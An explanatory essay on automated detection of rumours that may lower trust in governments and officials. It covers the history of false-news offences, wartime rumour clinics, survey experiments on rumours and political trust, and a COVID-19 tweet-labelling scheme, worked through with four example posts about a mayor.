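# Automated detection of rumours that damage trust in governments and public figures: political bias, chilling effects and who decides

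## What these systems are asked to judge

Automated rumour detection uses software to find unverified claims on social media and, in many systems, to estimate whether they are true. It developed in the 2010s as a branch of language processing, mostly for newsrooms and emergencies. Some designs also apply a trust criterion, which counts a post as harmful if it may lower confidence in a government, an official or another public figure. Falsehoods can be identified by comparing posts with facts, but true posts can damage reputations too, so a search for reputational damage will also find accurate reporting, satire and plain complaint.

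### Four posts about a mayor

Suppose a city has awarded the contract for a new bridge, and four posts about the mayor go round in the same week.

- (a) "The mayor took a €50,000 bribe from the builder." The author made this up.
- (b) "City hall wrote the tender so that only one firm could win." This is true, and the author links to the documents.
- (c) "The mayor's brother owns part of the winning firm." Nobody can confirm it that week. Months later a public inquiry does.
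- (d) "The bridge is a disgrace and so is the mayor." This is an opinion, with no factual claim in it to check.

All four may lower trust in the mayor. Whether a post is false and whether the loss of trust wrongs the mayor are separate questions.

| Post | Is it false? | May it lower trust? | Is the loss of trust a wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invented bribe | Yes | Yes | Yes: people think worse of the mayor for something that never happened |
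| (b) Rigged tender | No | Yes | No: the mayor's administration earned it |
| (c) Brother's share | Unknown that week; no, once the inquiry reports | Yes | Unknown that week; no, once the inquiry reports |
| (d) Harsh opinion | Neither true nor false | Yes | No: citizens may judge their mayor harshly |

Tender documents and bank records can settle whether a post is false. Finding out whether it lowers trust requires measuring its effect on readers. Whether that loss of trust is a wrong depends on what citizens may say about the people who govern them, and no record or survey can settle that. An English chief justice of 1704 would probably have answered "yes" in the last column for all four cases. The trust column also reads "yes" for all four, so it cannot distinguish the bribe case from the tender case.

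Posts (b), (c) and (d) are legitimate criticism, a term that covers true statements, opinions, satire, questions and good-faith allegations about those in power. Post (c) is also a rumour, and so is (a). A rumour is a claim in circulation that nobody has yet verified, and it may later prove true or false, or remain unverified. In their survey of the field, *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) complain that some studies had defined rumours as false information instead. Under that definition, a system would have to treat (c) as false or miss it. In the week of posting, (a) and (c) look much alike because each alleges a corrupt tie to the builder without proof.

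Who verifies a claim also matters. The survey counts a claim as unverified when it lacks supporting evidence or confirmation from an authoritative source, though it allows that an eyewitness may sometimes count as one. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024), a study of American election rumours, goes further and defines a rumour by its unofficial source. Relying on official sources works well enough for a report of a burst dam, but when the claim is about the mayor, the official source is also the person accused.

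Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Whoever wrote post (a) is spreading disinformation. A neighbour who believes the story and passes it on word for word is spreading only misinformation, so the text alone cannot show whether a post is disinformation.

### From collection to consequence

The central part of a detection system is a classifier, a program that assigns posts to categories, usually by learning from examples that people have labelled. Much of the important work happens before and after it runs. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) describes the early steps in unusual detail, using as its example the August 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown.

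Researchers collected every tweet they could with the hashtag #ferguson over 17 days, more than 8.7 million. They kept only English tweets with about 100 retweets or more, because they reasoned that a claim few people repeat is not yet a rumour. That left 12,595. A team of Swiss journalists read 1,185 of these, from four days of the unrest, with the replies available for context. This took nearly eight hours, an average of 23.5 seconds a thread. The journalists marked 291 threads (24.6%) as rumours and sorted them into 42 stories. The largest, with 89 threads, was that Michael Brown had taken part in a robbery. Another, with a single thread, was that the Pentagon had supplied the county police with military-grade weapons.

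Several of those stories could lower trust in the police, but the journalists were not told to consider that. Their definition covered stories that were credible, hard to verify and likely to cause scepticism or anxiety. Adding a trust criterion would mean asking the people who label the stories one more question, and the classifier would learn from their answers.

Once trained, the classifier runs on new posts. The 2018 survey divides the work into four components. Detection picks out posts that contain rumours, and tracking gathers further posts about the same rumour. Stance classification sorts those posts by their attitude to the rumour, such as support or denial, and veracity classification estimates whether the rumour is true. In use, the system then flags the post, a step the survey's design does not include. The flag may lead to human review, a warning label, reduced reach, removal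 or a report to the authorities. Depending on who receives it, the flag on post (c) may lead a journalist to start making calls or a police officer to visit the author.

A false positive is a flagged post that does not belong to the category sought, so what counts as an error depends on the category. Flagging the rigged-tender post is an error if the category is "false claims", and it will show up as one in testing, but it is correct if the category is "posts that may lower trust in an official". A system designed for the second category could score perfectly in testing while flagging every accurate report of corruption in the city.

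### Offences of false news and ill opinion

Rulers used both categories long before computers. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Zundel* (1992) traces the false-news offence to the Statute of Westminster of 1275, which forbade anyone to tell or publish "any false News or Tales" that might cause discord or slander between the king and his people or the great men of the realm. The law reflected a fear that an offended lord might answer an insult with arms. Its wording required a falsehood as well as the prospect of discord, so post (a) fits it but post (b) does not.

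The requirement of falsehood did not last. In 1606 the Star Chamber, a court of the king's councillors, recognised the separate offence of seditious libel in a case about ridicule of the clergy. According to Gray (2019) in *The offence of sedition*, the judges reasoned that contempt for public figures could reflect on the monarch who had appointed them, and truth was no defence. In June 1672 Charles II targeted both false news and political talk in *A proclamation to restrain the spreading of false news*, whose title continues "and licentious talking of matters of state and government". The law also reached beyond printers and pamphleteers. Fox, in *Rumour, News and Popular Political Opinion in Elizabethan and Early Stuart England*, draws on court records of people from the lower levels of society charged with spreading false reports or speaking seditious words.

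Chief Justice Holt gave the trust criterion its plainest early statement in 1704, at the trial of the journalist John Tutchin. He held that no government could survive if men went unpunished for "possessing the people, with an ill opinion of the government", because every government needed the people to "have a good opinion of it". His argument has some merit beyond the government's self-interest, since a state that nobody trusts will struggle to collect taxes or keep the peace. But it does not distinguish between an ill opinion based on lies and one based on facts. Under Holt's rule, printing (b) was as dangerous as printing (a), and printing (d) was almost as dangerous.

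Parliament made truth a defence in libel cases in 1843 and repealed the 1275 offence in 1887, long after it had fallen out of use. Canada, perhaps through an oversight, put a version into its criminal code in 1892. Prosecutors there had to prove that a statement was false, that the accused knew it, and that it was likely to cause "injury or mischief to a public interest". Although this wording was far narrower than Holt's rule, a court in 1907 convicted an American settler in Alberta over posters that read "Americans not wanted in Canada" and urged newcomers to investigate before buying land. The court counted the chance that Americans would follow this advice as an injury to the public interest.

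The Canadian court struck down the offence by four votes to three, in the case of a man who had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The majority thought the phrase "public interest" was almost limitless. In one of their examples, which is close to post (c), a resident says that a nuclear plant is destroying local children's health, and studies later find the injury to be minimal. The dissenting judges answered that the offence covered only deliberate lies, and that courts could limit "public interest" to the rights in Canada's constitution. A designer who writes "harmful to society" into a labelling guide must also choose whether to leave the phrase open or limit it to a short list.

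### Rumour clinics

Serious scientific study of rumour began during the Second World War, and from the start it served governments that worried about morale. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* reports that after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Americans spread rumours of coming defeats and of officials taking pleasure drives while everyone else was short of petrol. Such stories threatened support for the war and compliance with rationing.

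In March 1942 the Boston Herald opened a "rumor clinic", a weekly column that printed rumours and rebutted them. Robert Knapp, a student of the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport, ran the state office that supplied it. The New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* describes a network of 300 "morale wardens" who listened for rumours, among them bartenders, waitresses and insurance salesmen. Similar clinics opened in other cities. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the clinics picked out the most persistent rumours and had reporters or volunteers check them, and the findings often ran on the front page. The clinics already used most of the steps in a modern detection system, but they responded to a flagged rumour by publishing a reply.

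The wartime researchers also sorted rumours into those that expressed fear, those that expressed a wish, and "wedge" rumours, which set people against some other group. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 65.9% of 1,000 rumours from the summer of 1942 were wedge rumours. These included stories against Black Americans, Jews and the British, as well as stories against the Roosevelt administration, so the figure does not separate distrust of the government from hatred of minorities.

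Knapp told The Harvard Crimson that the Axis had probably inspired only a small share of the rumours, and that most came from the frustration of people who wanted to fight but could not yet do so. Federal officials, by contrast, spoke of an Axis "rumor factory", a phrase that appears in the Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda*.

One wartime test closely resembles the bridge example. Floyd Allport, Gordon's brother, tested twelve false rumours about rationing on 537 residents of Syracuse, New York. Time's *Who Believes Rumors?* reports that the most widely believed, at 45%, was that a prominent official kept three cars and a large underground tank of petrol for personal use.

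Gordon Allport and Leo Postman turned the wartime material into a rule: the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. In symbols,

R ~ i × a

Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no rumour if either is zero. Officials can seldom make a subject matter less to people, but they can make the evidence less ambiguous by publishing it. Allport and Postman had some support for this from Pearl Harbor. Before President Roosevelt spoke about the naval losses there, 69% of a group of students believed the losses were worse than the government admitted. Five days after that survey, when he had given the speech, 46% of a similar group of different students believed this, though the speech was not the only news that week. The government had taken three weeks to issue an official statement on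 the attack, and Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* blames that delay, along with earlier mishandling of war news, for the fall in public confidence and the spread of rumours.

### The software of the 2010s

Social media gave researchers a running record of who repeated what and when, which the morale wardens could only sample. The largest European effort, PHEME, began in January 2014 and ran for 39 months with about €2.9 million of EU money. Its *Description of Work* (2016), an annex to the grant agreement, promises methods to "model, identify, and verify" claims as they spread. It lists brand and reputation management among the commercial uses, and says the project will benefit society by "enabling government organisations to keep track of and react to rumours spreading online". But the project's two case studies were in healthcare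 and journalism, and its annotators judged truth and evidence and were not asked about trust in officials.

The project's best-known product is a set of 330 Twitter threads about nine news events. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) used it to follow rumours from first appearance to resolution. Journalists marked each story as true, false or still unverified. True rumours tended to be resolved sooner than false ones. Before a rumour was resolved, users mostly supported it whether or not it was true, which is a reason to doubt any system that estimates truth by adding up users' reactions.

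One of the nine events concerned a head of state, Vladimir Putin, who did not appear in public for ten days in March 2015. Users speculated about illness, death and a palace coup. On the eleventh day he spoke and denied that he had been ill. His appearance disproved the rumour that he had died, but the public had only his word about his health. A labelling scheme that accepts official denials would still record the rumour of illness as false. The same problem applies to post (c) as long as city hall is the only body that has looked into it.

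### Why anyone would want a trust criterion

The case for acting on rumours is strongest in emergencies, when people who believe a false report about a flooded road or a closed shelter can die as a result. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when parts of New York had no power and many people relied on their phones for news, the federal emergency agency set up a web page for rumour control. In 2013 American stock markets fell after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that a bomb had hit the White House and injured President Obama.

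Public health depends more directly on trust. Most people can't check a vaccine trial themselves, so they judge a vaccine by whether they trust the agency that recommends it. An invented story that the health minister's family had secretly refused the vaccine might do more damage than a false claim about the vaccine itself, and a system that looked only for medical errors would miss the story.

Post (a) could also lead people to threaten the mayor at home, or a clerk who merely processed the tender, and a correction weeks later would not undo those threats. A foreign government that wanted to weaken the country could spread the same post through hundreds of fake accounts, using the bridge as a pretext to damage public confidence.

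American elections provide both the strongest evidence for this side and its hardest problem. In 2020, marker pens bled through ballot papers in Maricopa County, Arizona, and many people wrongly concluded that someone meant to cancel conservative votes. The ballots were designed for those pens, and the votes were counted. Prochaska and colleagues cite evidence that disinformation about that election played a role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In 2022, tabulating machines in the same county did fail, and voters accurately reported this online. Their posts still fed the false story of widespread fraud, because readers already had that story in mind. A filter for falsehood would have let the voters' reports through, but a filter for lost trust in elections might have caught them, along with the news that the machines needed fixing.

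Truth labels also do not rank rumours by importance. One of the nine events in the Twitter study was a false rumour that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto, which led some people to queue for nothing. The Associated Press hoax matters more, but both are labelled "false", so the label does not help a reviewer who is short of time choose between them. Around 2020, this sort of reasoning led designers and legislators to consider harm as well as truth. An annotation scheme for COVID-19 tweets asked people to judge both whether a post was false and whether it could hurt society, and Singapore's 2019 statute against online falsehoods listed reduced public confidence in the government among the harms it was meant to prevent. A harm score that covers only panic or dangerous cures does not penalise the mayor's critics. If the score also counts lost confidence, the true report of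 the rigged tender can score as high as the invented bribe, and higher if more people believe it.

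## Whether lost trust is a harm, and what causes it

A designer who includes lost trust in a harm score assumes that some posts lower trust and that this is bad. Political scientists have tested the first assumption in several countries, mostly with survey experiments. False accusations lower trust in governments, but so do well-documented reports of corruption, and some false stories raise trust. Experiments cannot settle whether a loss of trust is bad, because that depends on whether people had good reason to lose it.

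### False accusations and official rebuttals

During the 2012 American election season, Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, spread the claim that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had manipulated its job figures for political reasons. *How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government* (Einstein and Glick, 2015) describes an experiment based on that episode. Some participants, chosen at random, read a newspaper-style article that reported good economic news, repeated the claim and quoted a credible source calmly rebutting it. Whatever their party, they then expressed far less confidence in a range of government institutions, including ones unrelated to job figures, than people who had not met the claim. The comparison covered 493 people recruited from a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

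In the same experiment, the loss of trust disappeared when the researchers first asked readers whether they believed the claim. Einstein and Glick think the question prompted people to consider the claim more carefully. So the same article lowered trust in one group but not in another. This makes trust damage hard to label, because an annotator could not have predicted the effect from the article's wording.

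In two experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024), general news about misinformation had no measurable effect on political trust, though it made people trust news on social media less and print news more. The damage in the American jobs case may therefore have come from the specific accusation.

Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, measured belief and trust separately in two experiments in 2012, with 631 and 799 Chinese internet users. Nearly four in five participants were in their twenties, so they were much younger than Chinese internet users as a whole. The first experiment used rumours about a high-speed train collision near Wenzhou. According to one viral rumour, a foreign victim's family had received €30 million while each Chinese family got 915,000 yuan (about $145,000). The government denied this and said it had treated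 every victim the same. Some participants read the rumours, others read the rumours and an official rebuttal, and a control group read neither.

Huang reports in an article for the political science site Good Authority that the rumour made people more likely to think their government favoured foreigners. The rebuttal lowered their belief in the €30 million claim but did not convince them that the government treated Chinese and foreign citizens equally. Members of the Communist Party believed rumours about the government almost as readily as everyone else.

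He explains that people often treat a rumour as a warning about a larger problem, so they can stop believing the figure and still hold the grievance. Chinese internet users had real cases to draw on. One father, whose daughter had suffered kidney damage from tainted baby formula, asked for more compensation and spent five years in jail for "blackmail" before a higher court declared him innocent. If a false story about a train crash reminds someone of that case, it is hard to say how much of the lost trust the rumour caused, or whether the lower opinion is mistaken.

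The rebuttals that did restore trust either offered solid and vivid evidence or came from a public figure whom people saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government. Similarly, *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) reports an American experiment in which statements from unlikely sources could, in some circumstances, lead people to reject rumours about the 2010 health reforms, whatever their own politics. Officials cannot rely on such critics for long, because a critic who regularly defends the government will stop looking independent.

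Officials cannot judge a rebuttal by whether the rumour stops circulating, because people may stop sharing a rumour they still believe. *Wedging and Chilling*, a working paper on an episode of online activism in China, reports that official rebuttals reduced sharing, particularly among dissenters, but did not change what people believed.

A false rumour can damage trust in someone other than its target. *Reactions to China-linked Fake News* (2022) describes an experiment with a false rumour about Taiwan's government that participants could connect with mainland China. Reading the rumour and its rebuttal worsened their opinion of the mainland. An annotator asked to guess whom the rumour would damage would probably have named Taiwan's government.

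### False stories that raise trust

Readers in Einstein and Glick's study lost confidence whichever party they supported. People who choose their own reading may react differently, because many of the false stories they find make the side they already support look good.

Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed some 3,000 Americans in late October 2018 and again about a month later, after the midterm elections. Of these, 227 also let the researchers record their web browsing between the surveys. The researchers counted people as exposed to fake news if they had visited any site on an existing list of fake-news domains. They then tested whether exposure predicted trust in the second survey, adjusting for each person's trust in the first and for party, income, news reading and other differences.

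Exposure to the sites was associated with a 5% fall in trust in the media across the political spectrum. It was also associated with a 4% rise in trust in political institutions, and an 8% rise for Congress. Only strong liberals who had visited the sites trusted political institutions less. Republicans then held the White House and both houses of Congress, and most of the sites leaned far to the right, so moderate and conservative readers mostly saw support for the people in power.

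These figures come from a small group of people who chose what they read, so someone whose confidence in Congress was already rising may have sought out such sites. Ognyanova and colleagues say they cannot be certain that the visits caused the changes in trust. They did check whether a rightward slant alone could explain the pattern. Visits to legitimate right-leaning news sites were associated with more trust in the White House, but not with more trust in the other political institutions or less trust in the media.

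A survey experiment in China gives firmer evidence that falsehoods can raise trust. With 2,236 participants, it tested misinformation that made the economy or air pollution look better than it was. The false reports increased support for the government. After credible sources corrected them, trust and support remained at least as high as in the control groups.

Someone applying a trust criterion would not flag those reports, but the American stories would be harder to judge. One of the most-read fake stories in 2018 accused Democrats of trying to discourage gun owners from voting. A rule protecting "the government" would not have covered it, because the Democrats were in opposition, but a rule protecting "public figures" might have. If the Democrats then took power, the first rule would cover the same story.

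### Documented scandals

On 31 January 2013 the newspaper El País published papers by Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of Spain's governing Partido Popular. They indicated that the party had received illegal contributions and used them to pay cash bonuses to senior members. The European Social Survey, a large academic survey of public attitudes, had begun interviewing in Spain eight days earlier. The timing was a coincidence, so people who answered just before the leak are a reasonable comparison group for those who answered just after.

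The 230 people interviewed before the leak gave politicians an average trust score of 2.3 on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 10. The 1,198 interviewed between the leak and the end of February gave them 1.8. After adjusting for age, education, employment, region and past vote, the gap was 0.45 points, larger than the gap between people who had voted for the winning party and people who had not. Those who had voted for the Partido Popular lost about as much trust as everyone else.

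The effect faded from 0.50 points in the first week to 0.32 across all interviews up to 12 May, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. That average still includes the February interviews, so the effect by May was presumably smaller. The exact size is somewhat uncertain because the group interviewed before the leak was small and had fewer people in paid work.

Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2018), in *Trust no more?*, compared local corruption scandals in Spain between 1999 and 2009 with a 2009 survey of trust. People's perception of corruption gradually returned to its earlier level, but their trust in local politicians stayed down for longer. The researchers attribute this to other consequences of corruption, including fragmented local government and strained budgets. Residents may therefore have remained distrustful because their local government was still governing badly, which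 removing the original press reports would not have fixed.

Both the American jobs article and the Spanish papers lowered trust, and a survey that measured only confidence would record both as damage. They differ in the evidence behind their accusations. In Spain, that evidence was in dispute when trust fell. Four days after the leak, the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, said that "nothing was true, except for a few things".

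### When officials deny a true story

A politician can gain from a false denial. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises survey experiments in which over 15,000 Americans read about real scandals. Calling a true scandal "fake news" helped the politician with voters of different parties, though less so when there was video of the wrongdoing. The tactic can create doubt about the story and rally the politician's core supporters.

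Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, studied what happens when a government's denial of a rumour turns out to be false, with well-known cases from China in mind. In 2012 state security took away Wang Lijun, a vice-mayor, after he went to an American consulate, but his city's government said he was having a "vacation-style treatment" for his health. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, authorities reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues of a disease resembling SARS. He died of COVID-19, and the state later declared him a martyr.

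According to Big Think's *Study*, a magazine account of the research, three groups of people in China answered questions about a rumoured change to car registration. One group read the rumour, another read the government's denial, and the third learned that the rumour had proved true after the government had denied it. People who read the denial believed the rumour less than those who had seen only the rumour. People in the third group believed the rumour more and the denial less, and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

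Three weeks later the researchers showed a new rumour and a new denial to the third group and to people who had not taken part before. Those who had seen the first denial fail were much less likely than the newcomers to believe the second, and were less satisfied with the government. The researchers had recruited the newcomers separately, so part of the difference could reflect who came back for the second survey. But the effect was still present after three weeks, whereas the effects of most political messages fade within days.

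Suppose that city hall denies post (c), about the mayor's brother, and a system flags the post because of that denial. Residents may well believe city hall for some months. Once the inquiry confirms the brother's share, they have reason to distrust city hall for the false denial as well as for the bridge. The experiments did not measure trust in a platform that had enforced a false denial, but the platform would probably get some of the blame.

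### Trust that people have reason to hold

The case against treating lost trust as a harm is that trust serves citizens well only when officials are reliable. Citizens cannot inspect every contract, so they rely on officials, and trusting a crooked one leaves them exposed. Ognyanova and colleagues apply this reasoning to false stories that flatter a government. They argue that an unwarranted rise in confidence is also a problem, because people who think too well of their government may see no need to act.

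Suppose the city awards seven in ten contracts honestly, and residents who read one of the posts change their guess at that figure.

| Post read | Guess before | Guess after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Rigged tender, true | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| (a) Invented bribe | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| (b) Rigged tender, true | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (a) Invented bribe | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

A citizen who loses trust for good reason has learned something, but a measure of lost trust doesn't distinguish this from a mistaken loss of trust. The first two residents lose the same amount of trust, although one ends up with an accurate view of the city and the other with a mistaken one.

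In the last two rows, the third resident reads a true report and becomes far too cynical, while the fourth believes a lie and arrives at the right figure by luck. Judging a post by whether its readers ended up with a more accurate opinion of the government would therefore be a mistake. In a real city nobody knows the true figure anyway, but anyone can check the claim about the tender against the documents, which is a good reason to start from the claim.

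Defenders of a trust criterion can accept all of this and still argue that general distrust does harm, even when officials have partly earned it. A health agency that concealed a side effect of one drug deserves less trust, but a parent who then refuses an unrelated, sound vaccine puts a child in danger. There is evidence that distrust spreads this way. Einstein and Glick's readers lost confidence in institutions that the accusation did not involve, and in Europe national scandals tend to lower trust in European politics as well. Distrust may also sustain itself, if people who distrust an agency stop reading its warnings and so never see it get something right.

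A filter for falsehood may miss much of what discourages people from getting vaccinated. According to the Pulitzer Center, research in Science found that some unflagged vaccine stories reached far more people than all the vaccine content flagged as misinformation. Those stories may therefore have affected attitudes more than outright fake news did.

Elections raise the same difficulty. When tabulating machines malfunctioned in Maricopa County in 2022, staff told voters to put their ballots in "Box 3", for counting at another site. Many people online took this ordinary fallback as further proof of fraud. Prochaska and colleagues attribute the reaction to what they call a "deep story", a broad account of the world that people use to interpret new events. False claims in 2020 had built up such a story about stolen elections. Kate Starbird, one of the researchers, told the Pulitzer Center, "Disinformation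 is not a piece of content. It's a strategy." If she is right, judging posts one at a time will always miss part of the problem. A trust criterion would not solve this, and it would also catch voters' true reports.

Lost trust can also cost money. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and called the agency's data "rigged". *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply afterwards. It uses that rise to make a rough estimate that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget.

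That estimate supports the view that trust is valuable, but the episode also shows why it is hard to protect trust with a classifier. A president was attacking an agency of his own government, so anyone enforcing a rule against lowering confidence in the government would have to decide whether to shield the agency from the president or the president from people who criticised the dismissal. The loss of trust also may not have been a mistake, because investors who thought the dismissal had made the agency less independent had a reason to rely less on its figures.

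The objection is right that distrust can have terrible results, such as an unvaccinated child or a voter who stays at home, but a rule can name those results directly. Hiding true reports to prevent them is also dangerous in an epidemic. The authorities who reprimanded Li Wenliang treated an early and accurate warning as a rumour, in the kind of emergency that defenders of a trust criterion have in mind.

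Preparing people for false rumours can also support justified trust without suppressing anything. In the two weeks before the 2024 American election, researchers tested AI-generated material about false election rumours in a study of 5,432 registered voters. The material took the form of either short articles or conversations with a chatbot. Both lowered belief in the rumours, and the effect remained when researchers questioned 4,385 people in mid-November. Both also raised trust in elections before polling day. The articles cost less and reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did.

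The case is harder when a report is true but its readers may overreact and there may be no time to explain. If the rigged tender came to light during a flood, and people were likely to ignore the mayor's evacuation order because of it, a newspaper might reasonably hold the story for a day. Only the evacuation would justify the delay, not the mayor's standing, so the newspaper would have no reason to wait once the water went down.

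### What a definition has to contain

"Lowers trust in a government or an official" does not work as a definition of harm because it covers the report of the rigged tender (b) as well as the invented bribe (a). It also misses falsehoods that flatter those in power, and whether a story counts as harmful can change with the next election. A defensible definition should require a post to meet three conditions.

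The post must first make a false factual claim. This excludes (b), and also (d), the harsh opinion, because it makes no factual claim. It also excludes (c) during the months before the inquiry reports, because the claim has not yet been shown to be false. But if the inquiry had found that the brother owned nothing, the system would have left a damaging falsehood in circulation for months. In the meantime, city hall could have published the firm's ownership records, the sort of solid evidence that, in Huang's experiments, restored trust.

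The definition must then name a harm beyond the loss of trust. For post (a), this might be threats against the clerk who processed the tender. A false accusation of bribery also injures the mayor personally, just as a false accusation of poisoning customers would injure a baker. The definition may count that injury too, but only if it protects the baker on the same terms. Otherwise "harm to reputation" becomes a special protection for people in office, and in practice the definition again counts lost trust as a harm.

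The third condition is evidence that the false claim contributes to the named harm. Most research on trust has not shown this. Einstein and Glick measured confidence in institutions, and Huang measured belief and trust, but neither study followed readers to see whether they refused a vaccine, stayed away from the polls or threatened anyone. A designer who cites such experiments has evidence that a false claim lowers trust, but still needs evidence that lower trust contributes to the harm.

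Proving that second step for every post would be impossible, since a single post is seldom the only cause of an outcome. A designer could instead prove it for a type of claim. If there were good evidence that false reports of closed polling stations keep voters at home, for example, a new post of that type could qualify without a separate study. "Claims that make officials look bad" is too broad a type, because people who read such claims may respond in many different ways, including by voting.

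## Turning the idea into labels

A classifier learns a definition of harm only through the questions that annotators answer. These questions have to be short, because one person may read hundreds of posts and cannot investigate each one. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) presents a labelling scheme that covers harm as well as truth, along with a pilot set of labelled tweets. Most of the team worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and they wanted one set of labels to serve journalists, fact-checkers, platforms and governments.

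### Seven questions about a tweet

The pilot used tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020, each with at least 500 retweets. Annotators labelled 504 in English and 218 in Arabic. The table gives the English results, and the tweets not counted in the "yes" column include a few that annotators were unsure about.

| What the annotator decides | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Q1. Does the tweet contain a factual claim that someone could verify? | 305 of 504 |
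| Q2. Does it appear to contain false information? | 37 of 305 |
| Q3. Will it affect or interest the general public? | 241 of 305 |
| Q4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | 125 of 305 |
| Q5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 160 of 305 |
| Q6. Is it harmful to society, and why? | 107 of 504 |
| Q7. Should a government entity pay attention to it? | 179 of 504 |

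Annotators who find no factual claim in a tweet skip Q2 to Q5 and go straight to the last two questions, which cover harm to society and government attention. An opinion therefore gets those two labels but no truth label.

For Q2, annotators judge whether the claim in a tweet appears true, but they do not establish whether it is. They can see the whole tweet and any link in it, and a link to a reputable source may persuade them. For Q4, they rate the tweet on a five-point scale from "definitely not harmful" to "definitely harmful". For Q6, they choose the reason it is harmful, such as panic, hate speech, a bad cure, or a rumour or conspiracy theory. They can also mark it as a joke or sarcasm, which counts as not harmful.

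In the pilot, annotators judged 125 of the 305 tweets with a factual claim to be harmful, but only 37 seemed false to them and another 45 left them unsure. They therefore judged at least 43 tweets to be harmful but free of false information, even if all 82 false or doubtful tweets were among the harmful ones. The published counts don't show what those tweets said, but some may have been racist remarks attached to a correct figure, or accurate news that might frighten people. A classifier trained on the harm answers would learn to label some posts harmful even when they don't seem false.

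### The mayor's critics under the scheme

The scheme's authors wrote it for a pandemic, so applying it to the bridge contract takes some guesswork. An annotator who followed the instructions closely might label the four posts like this:

| Post | Seems false? (Q2) | Harmful to society or a person? (Q4) | Harmful to society? (Q6) | Government attention? (Q7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invented bribe | Unsure | Yes | Yes, a rumour | Yes, blames authorities |
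| (b) Rigged tender | No, it links to documents | Yes, it damages the mayor | No | Yes, blames authorities |
| (c) Brother's share | Unsure | Yes | Yes, a rumour | Yes, blames authorities |
| (d) Harsh opinion | Not asked | Not asked | No | Yes, blames authorities |

The accurate report of the rigged tender is hard to label under Q4, which covers harm to society or to a person. The report harms the mayor, who may lose the next election over it, and the instructions make no exception for deserved harm. An annotator could reasonably judge that exposing the tender helps society more than it hurts the mayor, but has no box for recording that judgement.

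Q6 lists spreading a rumour as a harm, which creates a problem for the unproven story about the mayor's brother. This was the most common harm in the pilot, with 42 of the 107 harmful tweets. An annotator who uses the ordinary meaning of "rumour", an unconfirmed story, must mark the post as harmful in the week it appears. The inquiry later confirms the story, but too late to change the label.

All four posts look alike under Q7, where an annotator can say that a government entity should notice a tweet because it "blames authorities", meaning government authorities or leading politicians. In the pilot, annotators gave this answer for 81 English tweets, which is 16% of the whole set and 45% of the tweets marked for government attention. Blame was the most common reason by a wide margin. These were popular tweets from one frightening month, so the share among ordinary tweets could be quite different.

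Annotators record blame under Q7 and judge harm separately, so the scheme does not treat blame as harmful in itself. The stated purpose of Q7 is to find information that a government could use to plan or respond. If nurses in March 2020 were complaining that their hospital had no masks, a health ministry had good reason to read their tweets. Q7 also lists advice, calls for action and questions that need an official answer, all of which a responsive government would want to see.

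The paper's abstract is less careful, listing "mistrust in the authorities" as a kind of malicious content alongside racism and fake cures. The scheme has no matching answer, so annotators who had absorbed that idea would have had to record it under "other" harms or the rumour option. The paper's short ethics statement warns that malicious actors could misuse the models. But a government that wanted a list of its critics would need only the Q7 labels, and this would not technically be misuse, because the labels are partly meant for finding tweets that blame the authorities.

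### Measuring agreement

Anyone who assesses a labelled dataset will want to know whether different people would have given the same labels. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose five people decide whether each of the four posts about the mayor is harmful to society. Five people make ten pairs, and a pair agrees on a post if both gave the same answer.

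| Post | Votes for "harmful" | Votes for "not harmful" | Pairs that agree, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invented bribe | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| (b) Rigged tender | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (c) Brother's share | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (d) Harsh opinion | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Of the 40 pairs, 28 agree, so observed agreement is 0.7. Ten of the 20 votes were for "harmful", so two votes drawn at random would both be "harmful" a quarter of the time and both "not harmful" another quarter. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

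Alam and colleagues report agreement of over 0.9 on whether a tweet contains a factual claim. Agreement was about 0.4 to 0.5 for most of the questions they regard as wholly or partly subjective, though it reached 0.8 for Q5, on the need for a fact-checker. It was around 0.5 for Q6, on harm to society. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement.

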